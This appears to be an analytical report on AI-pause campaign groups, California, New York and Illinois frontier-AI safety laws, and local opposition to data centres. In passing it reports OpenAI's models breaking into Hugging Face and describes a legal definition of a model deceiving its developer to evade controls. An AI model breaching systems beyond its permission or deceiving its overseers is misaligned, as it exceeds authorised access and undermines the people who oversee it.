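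Stop AI's members did not entirely agree on what a blockade could achieve. The group's proposal says that a small number of people could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), an organiser of a sit-in planned for that October quotes this claim but then makes a more modest one, that a small group could be "a thorn in OpenAI's side" and attract attention, while stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The organiser also says the group will not work with anyone whose plans are not peaceful.

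### Stop AI's demands, and a march that was not its own

Stop AI's full proposal is undated, but it mentions a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024. The group asks governments to ban general-purpose AI permanently, destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4, and disband the companies devoted to making them. PauseAI wants to stop only new training and unsafe releases.

The proposal also covers many more issues than the slogan of a ban on artificial general intelligence suggests. Stop AI wants to let the members of any profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. It would outlaw all AI-generated images, video, audio and text, and destroy any that already exist. It would also ban AI in mass surveillance and censorship, stop developers from openly releasing large models, and prohibit AI in fields where biased systems do more harm than good, such as insurance claims.

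Its technical threshold is less carefully worked out. The group would first ban systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, then lower the limit to 10<sup>12</sup> to stay ahead of more efficient training methods. It says this would leave room for some specialised tools, though there wouldn't be much. An ordinary laptop can perform 10<sup>12</sup> operations in about a second, and AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the boom in deep learning, took several hundred thousand times as many to train. The group seems to have confused a total number of operations with a number per second, because it compares the limit with the speed of IBM's Watson, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The group accepts that removing existing systems could cause infrastructure to collapse and considers that better than extinction.

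In a press release of 24 July, Stop AI (2025) asked only for a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence and the closure of OpenAI and every other project working towards it. The release left out the earlier demands on surveillance, insurance and AI-generated pictures but did not withdraw them. These omissions are weak evidence of narrowing, because a one-page protest announcement will nearly always cover fewer issues than a policy paper. The central demand was as strong as before and still aimed at governments.

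The demands made at a march through San Francisco on 14 November 2026 were not Stop AI's. *Protest calls for AI treaty* (Middlebrook, 2026) reports that members of Stop AI and PauseAI attended, but that Stop the AI Race, founded by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, organised it. The organisers demanded only that President Trump and President Xi Jinping agree an AI treaty at a summit in China the following week, and their banner read "AI TREATY NOW". The speeches covered more issues. A speaker from the environmental group Food & Water Watch, for example, called for a halt to data centres and complained of polluted waterways, lost jobs and data leaks.

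### Hunger strikes and conditional pledges

Stop the AI Race grew out of hunger strikes that three people held outside AI companies in September 2025. Reichstadter, outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, called on the company to stop at once and help end the race. Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind in London, instead asked Demis Hassabis to promise that DeepMind would stop developing more powerful models if every other leading company, including those in China, did the same.

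Early in 2026 the reporter Emily Chang asked Hassabis about a pause, and he answered favourably. PauseAI announced that he would support one and wrote, "So one down, two to go!" Stop The AI Race (2026) was a little more cautious, saying that he was "open to it" but saw international coordination as a bottleneck. Both groups presented his answer as a result of pressure, but neither offered evidence beyond the order of events. PauseAI said it had first made the request two years earlier, and Stop The AI Race pointed to its own request in September.

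In March the campaign took the request to Sam Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It chose them partly because of what they had already said. At Davos, Amodei had said that if coordination were possible, he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. The campaigners wanted Amodei to turn the remark into a public commitment.

The value of a company's promise to stop if the others do depends on what the companies want. Commentators often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on whatever the others do, even though all of them would prefer that everyone stopped. If that is right, a conditional promise changes little unless somebody enforces it. But if each company would rather stop provided that the others do, only mistrust keeps them going, and public promises backed by auditors might remove that mistrust. What Amodei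 and Hassabis said fits the second description, though they gave up nothing by saying it.

Even sincere promises would not start a pause by themselves. If every company promises to stop once all the others have stopped, they can all keep their promises and still carry on training forever. Someone still has to set a date and verify that every company meets it. The pledge is more useful for removing an excuse, because a chief executive who has publicly agreed to stop if others do can no longer tell a legislator that the company opposes a treaty on principle.

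The demand at a march on 11 July 2026 was the same conditional promise, addressed to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Before the march, *Michael Trazzi's quick takes* estimated that about 200 people from 13 groups would take part, and argued that an executive who "expects" to slow down has not committed to anything.

The executives then started asking for government limits themselves. In July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 30 November, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, Amodei suggested that Congress require independent audits and let the government block training or releases. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model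 to develop the next one. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

These proposals go further than the campaigners' pledge in one way, because a law would bind every company in the country, not only those that volunteer. They fall well short of it in another, because a wait between models would not end the race and Amodei's plan for Congress could not bind Chinese laboratories.

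Once company heads had begun to ask for intervention, the campaign needed a government that could intervene. Trazzi called a protest at short notice to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city, arguing that Altman and Amodei had asked for government action and the federal government had not responded. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen people at a protest on 17 September, which may have been this one. The companies have offices in the city but train their models in data centres elsewhere, so an emergency order probably would not have stopped much.

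In November the campaign changed its target again, to the presidents of the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI. Fourteen months earlier it had targeted a single executive. On the day of the San Francisco march, protesters in Paris planned to walk from the American embassy to the Chinese one to make the same request, according to L'Agenda Militant Indépendant's *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*. The campaign's vocabulary had also changed. A volunteer told Middlebrook that society should "pace the frontier of AI development", which is almost the title of Amodei's essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

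### ControlAI

ControlAI started with a demand at least as strong as PauseAI's. It grew out of Conjecture, an AI company in London. In November 2023 its founder, Andrea Miotti, co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft treaty for a worldwide moratorium on training AI models with more than a set amount of computing power. A related proposal would have allowed the most advanced AI research at one international laboratory and banned it everywhere else.

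ControlAI's early public campaigns were tied more closely to the legislation of the day. It opposed attempts to exempt general-purpose models from the European Union's AI Act, then spent the first half of 2024 campaigning for a ban on deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of real people). In October 2024 it returned to its original subject with *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.

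ControlAI then took a milder statement to British politicians. It warned of extinction and said that superintelligence would endanger national security, but it asked the government only to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 MPs and peers had signed by December 2025. Few of them would have signed a call for a 20-year prohibition, but backbenchers routinely press governments to keep their promises. ControlAI also gained a list of politicians who had acknowledged the risk, which it could use later to ask for more.

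So far the British government has accepted more of the argument than the demand. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. A parliamentary committee had called in September for a British AI bill. Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

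This order fits PauseAI's view that no country will pause alone. It fits ControlAI's work in Westminster less well, because a bill was the obvious thing for its supporters there to vote on. But unlike a treaty, principles can be agreed to without a government having to stop anything, and the government can cite the negotiations as a reason to delay its own law.

### The Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit in San Francisco, has moved from seeking AI companies' agreement to attacking one of them. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested keeping it that short so that more people could agree with it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei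 of Anthropic all signed. The center wanted to make it easier for experts to speak openly about extreme risks. The statement did not ask any particular body to act.

On 18 November 2026 the center published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. The center counted over 1,000 signatures within a week, from people ranging from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster.

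Both statements gained broad support by leaving out a remedy. As reported, the second criticises Anthropic without specifying what the company or any government should do, so by the definition used here it is closer to a grievance than a demand. The timing may partly make up for this omission, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and prospective investors would be attentive to doubts about its conduct.

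PauseAI does not expect any company to stop alone, but the center's organisers criticised Anthropic for abandoning a promise to do so.

### Did the groups become more conservative?

The table compares early demands with the latest ones. Stop the AI Race appears alongside the four older groups because of its pledges.

| Group | Early demand | Latest demand | Breadth | Strength | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
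| PauseAI | Treaty to halt training beyond GPT-4 (2024 text) | The halt, plus company heads' support in principle and smaller British laws (2026) | Slightly wider | Programme stronger, immediate requests milder | Governments, then company heads as well |
| Stop AI | Permanent ban, destruction of existing models, limits on many uses (about the end of 2024) | Permanent ban and closure of OpenAI (July 2025) | Narrower in public, perhaps only for brevity | About the same | Governments throughout |
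| Stop the AI Race | Conditional pledge from Google DeepMind (September 2025) | US–China treaty (November 2026) | About the same | Stronger | One executive, then several, a city and two presidents |
| ControlAI | Global cap on computing for training (2023) | Binding British rules for the most powerful systems (2025) | About the same | Milder | Governments generally, then Britain's |
| Center for AI Safety | Extinction risk as a global priority (2023) | Public judgement against Anthropic (2026) | Narrower | No specific remedy in either | Nobody named, then one company |

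ControlAI is the campaign group that best fits Michels's theory. It is the most professional of them, it depends on good relations with politicians, and the demand it took to them was much milder than its first. But it began collecting MPs' signatures soon after publishing its plan for a 20-year prohibition, so it seems more likely to have chosen a request to suit MPs than to have abandoned its original goal.

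Michels's theory fits PauseAI less well. PauseAI now has paid staff, national chapters and central control over its name, which in his theory should make it cautious. Its refusal to break the law and its smaller British requests are cautious. But it ruled out breaking the law early, before it had much of an organisation to protect, and its programme has since become more ambitious. Its British staff also had no comfortable jobs to defend. In the spring of 2026 the chapter cost about £100,000 a year to run and had no secure funding beyond June.

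PauseAI's leaders also say they feel pressure to weaken the demand and have guarded against it. The British chapter thinks that having the demand in the group's name makes it harder to give up for short-term advantage. Members also disagree about what to demand. Gregory John Ward, PauseAI's coordinator in the San Francisco area, told Middlebrook that companies should withdraw some models they have already released, which the organisation does not ask for. Central control keeps the official demand milder than Ward would like, and more focused on extinction than many of the Australian recruits would like. Zald and Ash's distinction between control by a few leaders and conservatism is useful here, because a few leaders can keep a demand fixed without making it conservative.

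Their prediction about splits does worse, though a single case cannot settle it. They expected demanding groups to split more often, but PauseAI, the group that split here, asked relatively little of its members. The people who were ready to go to prison left and formed a group that asked more. After that, the movement's demands ranged more widely in strength, even though PauseAI's own programme had not changed. Anyone who averaged the two groups' demands would have concluded that the movement had become more radical, when in fact some of its members had changed organisations.

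Events outside the groups explain several changes better than the groups' age does. PauseAI gave up on ordinary summits after three of them failed to produce binding rules. Stop the AI Race turned from executives to governments after the executives began asking for limits themselves. The center's attack on Anthropic followed the company's decision to drop its promise. Zald and Ash's theory allows for such influences, but it is hard to refute because it lets goals become milder, become stronger or stay the same. Michels's prediction is easier to refute, but three years is too short a time to do so, since the German Social Democrats had been a party for more than three decades when he described them.

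## How do defeated bills come back smaller, and then grow?

Three years is long enough to track how a bill changes, though it may be too short to tell whether a campaign group has become more moderate. Legislatures publish each version of a bill, so anyone can check which clauses were removed, at what stage, and whether they came back. One proposal for regulating frontier AI failed in California in 2024, returned a year later in a smaller form, and then became the model for laws in New York and Illinois.

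### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it, and SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the center that released the 2023 statement on extinction; Encode Justice, which began as a youth group campaigning on AI; and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on inequality and corporate power.

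The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and more than $100 million worth of computing. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" that stopped the training and every copy the developer controlled. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The bill would have banned the release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

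If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that barely met the threshold, the penalty for a first violation could reach $10 million. A court could also award damages, including punitive damages. The court could compare the developer's protocol with those of its competitors to decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

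All this fell far short of a pause, because a company could still train a model of any size as long as it took the precautions.

Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and said California might well have to act without Congress. But he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him and said the bill would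 have stifled innovation.

The sponsors promised the same day, in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), to keep working on legislation.

### What SB 53 dropped and kept

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53. Its first version did little more than protect whistleblowers and plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers. Amendments in the Assembly added requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. The California Legislature's analysis *Artificial intelligence models* lists Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action as sponsors again, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto of the earlier bill, and it has been in force since January 2026.

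The table compares SB 1047 with the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $100 million of computing | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties only for companies with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
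| Safety plan | Must meet a duty of reasonable care | Company sets its own, publishes it and must follow it |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to stop training and all its copies | No duty |
| Release | Illegal if an unreasonable risk remains | No ban; company publishes a summary of its risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None; company discloses how far outside evaluators took part |
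| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | 10% to 30% of the cost of training computation, plus damages | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and advisers | Protects employees who work on safety risks |
| Cloud companies | Must identify customers who could train a covered model | No duty |
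| New state body | Board of Frontier Models | None |
| CalCompute | Planned | Planned |

The biggest change is in who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have allowed a court to find a company's precautions inadequate. Under SB 53, the company writes its own plan, and the state can fine it for breaking the plan but not for writing a weak one. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that the major developers were already publishing such plans voluntarily, and SB 53 made the practice compulsory and more uniform.

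The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed, which attracted less attention. SB 1047, the vetoed bill, would have counted any instance of a model acting without a user's request in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 counts a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophe has become materially more likely. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, nobody was hurt. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but it is debatable whether SB 53 does.

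SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. A company that fails to publish its plan can face a fine even if no harm follows, whereas SB 1047 reserved its large penalties for violations that caused or threatened harm.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto explain only part of this. SB 53 still selects models by computing power and reserves its heavier duties for rich companies, so it is at least as open to his complaint about a "false sense of security". It also takes no more account of how people use a system. The legislature did respond to his request for evidence, citing in SB 53 a report by experts he convened after the veto. But the changes mostly reduced what companies have to do, which addressed the kind of objection CalChamber had raised. A campaigner who took the veto message literally would have extended the bill to smaller models, which would probably have made it harder to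 pass.

### New York starts higher and lands nearby

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act shrank in a similar way over nine months. When Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required annual audits, protected whistleblowers and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. By the time it passed in June, the Senate had removed the audits and the whistleblower section. It kept the ban on unsafe releases and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

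New York legislators dropped the audits from the state's frontier AI bill before it reached Governor Kathy Hochul. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, wrongly attributes their loss to the rewrite she demanded. A campaign that blamed the governor for every loss would misjudge where this one occurred.

Hochul removed a good deal from the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that governors of New York can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that legislators agree to pass later in return for a signature. Axios's *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cites people who had seen her proposal and said she had crossed out the whole act and substituted a nearly verbatim copy of SB 53. Her stated objection, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's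 *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

After a stalemate, the legislators won some things back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that companies must report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has happened, while California's SB 53 allows 15 days. A new state office will oversee the law and can write further rules. The replacement text from the New York State Senate (2026) also requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each risk, while SB 53 requires them only to describe how they approach it.

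The final law dropped the ban on unsafe releases and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul also got the law to use California's revenue test to decide which companies it covers, instead of the legislators' test of spending on computing. As a result, most of its duties will not apply to a start-up that has raised billions but sells little, or to Chinese developers with low revenue. The final law is broader in one respect, because it applies to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, while the June version set the minimum at 100.

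Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the rewrite in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Gounardes called it "the strongest law in the country". Alex Bores, who sponsored it in the Assembly, said they had proved that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not the ceiling that some in the industry claimed.

### Illinois brings back the audit

Illinois supplied better evidence for Bores's view. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It closely follows the California and New York laws but, unlike them, requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, according to a summary by Carahsoft, which sells technology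 to governments.

Illinois has restored only part of what California dropped. Its auditor checks whether a company is following its own plan, whereas SB 1047's would have checked whether the company was meeting the duties in the law, including reasonable care and the ban on unsafe releases. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the Illinois bill, told Dougherty for *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) that a company could do everything in its plan, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. Wisor called the law "a huge step forward" but also wants outside evaluators to help judge when a model is ready for release. The audits will also start two years later than SB 1047's would have.

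Still, an audit of a weak plan has some value. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. Without an outside check, the state would mostly have to rely on the company's word or on a whistleblower.

The bill passed the Illinois House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported it, as did Anthropic. TechNet, an industry group, objected that private auditors would make "highly subjective determinations" without any national standard for AI safety. This worry is reasonable for 2028, because few such auditors exist. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives people about a year and a half to build the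 expertise.

SB 315 became stronger but still deals only with catastrophic risks from the largest models. Daniel Didech, who sponsored it in the Illinois House, had also introduced a broader bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which combined audits and safety plans for frontier models with protections for children who use chatbots.

### Defending the states' power to legislate

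While state legislators were working on these bills, members of Congress tried to override them with federal law, which is called preemption. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies and help China.

The attempt to block state AI laws gave campaigns something to defend. They could make one precise demand, that the section be removed from the bill, without taking a position on what state laws should contain. Child-safety groups wanted to keep laws that protect children online, musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against cloning their voices, and groups that fear human extinction from AI wanted to preserve bills like RAISE. Forty state attorneys general also objected, as did 17 Republican governors, who were partly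 defending their states' powers.

A late compromise could have divided these allies. It shortened the override to five years and exempted laws on child safety and performers' likenesses, as long as those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Groups worried about catastrophe would have gained nothing from it. But critics thought the condition made the exemptions nearly worthless, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who had negotiated the compromise, abandoned it. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the override. Senators were less united than the margin suggests, since Ted Cruz, the override's leading advocate, also voted to remove it once its defeat was clear.

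President Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed RAISE, he issued an executive order authorising federal lawsuits against states whose AI laws his administration regards as hindering innovation, as Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* describes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has contested every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

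The next proposal offered audits of AI companies in exchange for overriding state laws. On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the draft would apply to state laws on AI development and would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more often than Illinois does. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The trade might have tempted a group that cared mainly about catastrophic risk more than a privacy group like EPIC, but one safety group told Roll Call (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) that the draft did too little about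 the dangers of advanced AI.

By early December 2026 Congress had not overridden the state laws, so California's remained in force and the other two were due to take effect on 1 January. Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard has become possible.

The states, however, restrict local AI rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 voids any city or county rule adopted in 2025 or later on frontier developers' catastrophic risks, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves AI regulation to the state, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

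### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of SB 53 called it a critical first step, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A small law might lead to a larger one for three reasons. Once one state has settled the definitions, legislators elsewhere can concentrate on a single addition, as Illinois did with audits. Companies that already comply with most of a bill have less reason to fight the rest. The laws also create occasions to ask for more. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year from 2027, and New York's new office must publish an annual report from 2028 with any changes it recommends.

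But a small law can also reduce the political will for a larger one. A governor who has signed a law called an AI safety act can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies can treat its terms as the most that any state should require. New York is the best evidence of this, because SB 53 gave Hochul a ready-made text to replace a stronger bill. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would have gone further by barring states from enforcing anything stronger for three years.

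New York's case is not conclusive, though. Without SB 53 to copy, Hochul might have vetoed RAISE outright, as Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and New York would have had no law. In Illinois, the two earlier laws do not seem to have made legislators less interested in a third, stronger one.

Since SB 53, reporting deadlines have become shorter, fines for repeat violations have risen and audits have returned. These changes make it easier to hold companies to their own promises. None of the three laws has brought back the ban on unsafe releases, the shutdown requirement or the punitive damages, which would have limited what a company could do regardless of what it had promised. So there is decent evidence that a disclosure law can later be given stronger enforcement, but no evidence yet from the states that it can grow into a limit on development.

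The idea of blocking unsafe releases has returned from a different source, Amodei's November proposal to Congress. The proposal also covers training, so it goes further than the clause Newsom vetoed. The state laws may have made it easier to propose, but the summer's security failures are a more likely cause.

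## Why did stopping data centres become a demand about AI?

No state law on frontier AI has prevented a company from building anything, but town councils have blocked data centres using zoning powers that have nothing to do with AI. In October 2024, a few weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the six aldermen of Peculiar, Missouri, unanimously stopped a $1.5 billion data centre.

### Why a building is easier to stop than a model

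A company can train a model without the public knowing, but it can't hide a 500-acre building site. To build a data centre, it needs suitably zoned land, permits, a power connection and usually water for cooling. Cooling can take hundreds of thousands of gallons a day, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Data center backlash unites some Missouri and Kansas towns against lawmakers* (2026). Each approval gives opponents a meeting to attend and an official to press. Local authorities make most of these decisions, so even a White House that favours data centres has limited control over the delays, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*.

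Voters can also remove officials who support data centres. In June 2023, residents of Cascade Locks, Oregon, recalled two port officials who had backed a $100 million data centre, and the new board cancelled it the next month. Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out every council member who had supported an Amazon project. Removing officials doesn't always stop construction. In Independence, Missouri, nearly 70% of voters recalled a councilman on 1 September 2026 over tax incentives for a data centre, but work on the site was already under way (LeBeau, 2026, *United in Opposition*).

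The usual complaints are about noise, house prices, electricity bills and water. A zoning board can act on all of these without deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Pi and colleagues studied 43 disputes, and the factors they list as shaping the outcomes include tangible harm with an identifiable cause and the availability of an alternative. Both apply to data centres, because neighbours can point at the building they object to, and the developer can usually look for land elsewhere, which makes it easier for a council to refuse.

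### Peculiar, Missouri, 2024

The town of Peculiar has about 6,000 residents and is some 30 miles from Kansas City. *Peculiar Data Center* (Lewis, 2026), a University of Michigan case study, traces the project to 2023, when a large technology company approached the town's leaders. Residents heard about it in January 2024 but did not learn the company's name. The developer, Diode Ventures, wanted to build next to homes and wheat fields, and officials helped by adding data centres to the uses they allowed on light industrial land.

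Chad Buck, a wealthy local housebuilder, started a Facebook group called Don't Dump Data on Peculiar, which grew to almost 1,000 members. In a Washington Post article reprinted by the Press Herald, Buck describes travelling with neighbours to see Google's and Meta's data centres in Sarpy County, Nebraska. They found power lines and substations that looked "more like a maximum-security prison" than the developer's drawings, and Buck posted the pictures. He also asked for help from people who had fought data centres elsewhere. One of them, Gina Burgess, had driven more than 160 miles to film data centres in Ohio for her own campaign against Google in Indiana. A resident of Peculiar said the videos and photographs gave people information "that the city wasn't giving to us".

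The yard signs came from Chesterton, Indiana. Wendy Reigel, a former maths teacher there with no political experience, had learned that a developer called Provident wanted to build on the golf course beside her subdivision. Within two weeks she was addressing more than a hundred people in a park. In June 2024 she received 200 signs reading "No data center" on the day she learned that Provident was withdrawing its $1.3 billion plan. A few weeks later she sent them to Peculiar; their message was general enough to use in any town.

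At a public meeting on 15 August, Peculiar's city administrator confirmed that he and the mayor had signed non-disclosure agreements with Diode. The aldermen sent the proposal back to the planners that month. In early October the city announced an ordinance to remove data centres from its zoning code, and the aldermen approved it later that month. They said city staff had led them to believe a data centre was something like "software computer equipment manufacturing".

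Hardly any of the reported argument concerned AI. Bobby Riley, who works on the town's sewers, pointed out that its water mains were only six inches wide. Bailey Shelton had worked two retail jobs to save for a house near the site and feared it would lose value. Diode answered that the site's electrical work would not affect residential bills and that newer technology would limit the noise. Mayor Doug Stark called the opponents "boisterous and ill-informed" and said they might have cost the city, schools, fire district and county hundreds of millions of dollars. One opponent had first supported the project because she hoped it would pay for the police department, which worked out of a former video shop. Lewis concludes that the dispute damaged trust between residents and their leaders even though the residents won.

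The residents got what they wanted, but the developers kept looking for sites. After leaving Chesterton, Provident tried nearby Burns Harbor, where Reigel campaigned against it again, and it withdrew there too in the week that Peculiar celebrated. InkFreeNews' *Data Center Wave Stalls As Indiana Communities Push Back* (2025) reports that by May 2025 Provident or another company had proposed a data centre in Wheeler, in the same county as Chesterton. The Post found that people who fight these projects generally don't oppose all data centres. They want them built far from where people live and want officials to discuss them in public.

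### How much has local opposition stopped?

Most national counts come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs, a company that works for AI firms. Its newest figures are for the second quarter of 2026, when local opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion and 843 groups were campaigning in 49 states (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026). The previous quarter's total was 75 projects worth about $130 billion (Data Center Watch, *Q1 2026*, 2026). Fortune (2026) gives 48 projects and $156 billion for the whole of 2025.

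The trend depends on whether one counts projects or dollars. Data Center Watch's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) listed 20 affected projects worth $98 billion. Over the following year, the number of affected projects more than doubled, while their value fell by almost a third. A few very large projects can make up most of the dollar total.

The analysts search local news, government filings, petitions and social media. They count a project as blocked if the authorities refuse it or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition, and as delayed if opposition has disrupted the schedule but the developer is still pursuing it. When a developer withdraws a project and proposes something similar nearby, they count the new proposal separately. This rule greatly affects the total in their first report, which covered May 2024 to March 2025 and put the value of blocked projects at $18 billion. One Arizona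 project by the developer Tract accounts for $14 billion of that, more than three-quarters. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and by August had announced a similar one in the same area with the mayor's support.

Data Center Watch warns that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since developers also wait for power connections and ordinary permits. Exponent (2025), an engineering consultancy, notes that Data Center Watch's first report relied partly on language models to gather material. Data Center Watch now sells its project-level data, which makes its recent counts hard for outsiders to check. As a seller of reports on political risk, it also has some interest in that risk looking large, though this isn't evidence that its numbers are wrong.

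The research firm SemiAnalysis produced a second set of estimates, which cover only the effects of moratoria. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that places with local moratoria contain about 21 gigawatts of planned data centres, of which about 2.3 gigawatts will probably be late. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.) Most moratoria cover the wrong site or the wrong permit, or expire before the developer needs the approval. Both sets of figures can be right, because opponents often stop a project without a moratorium, through a zoning vote or by wearing the developer down.

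### From town pauses to state freezes

American communities adopted more than 300 data centre bans and moratoria between 2023 and the end of June 2026, the vast majority of them in 2026 (Chang, 2026, *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*). Most last months and give officials time to write rules. St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in August. Its residents had spent a year trying to find out which company was behind a proposed 440-acre site, and it turned out to be Google.

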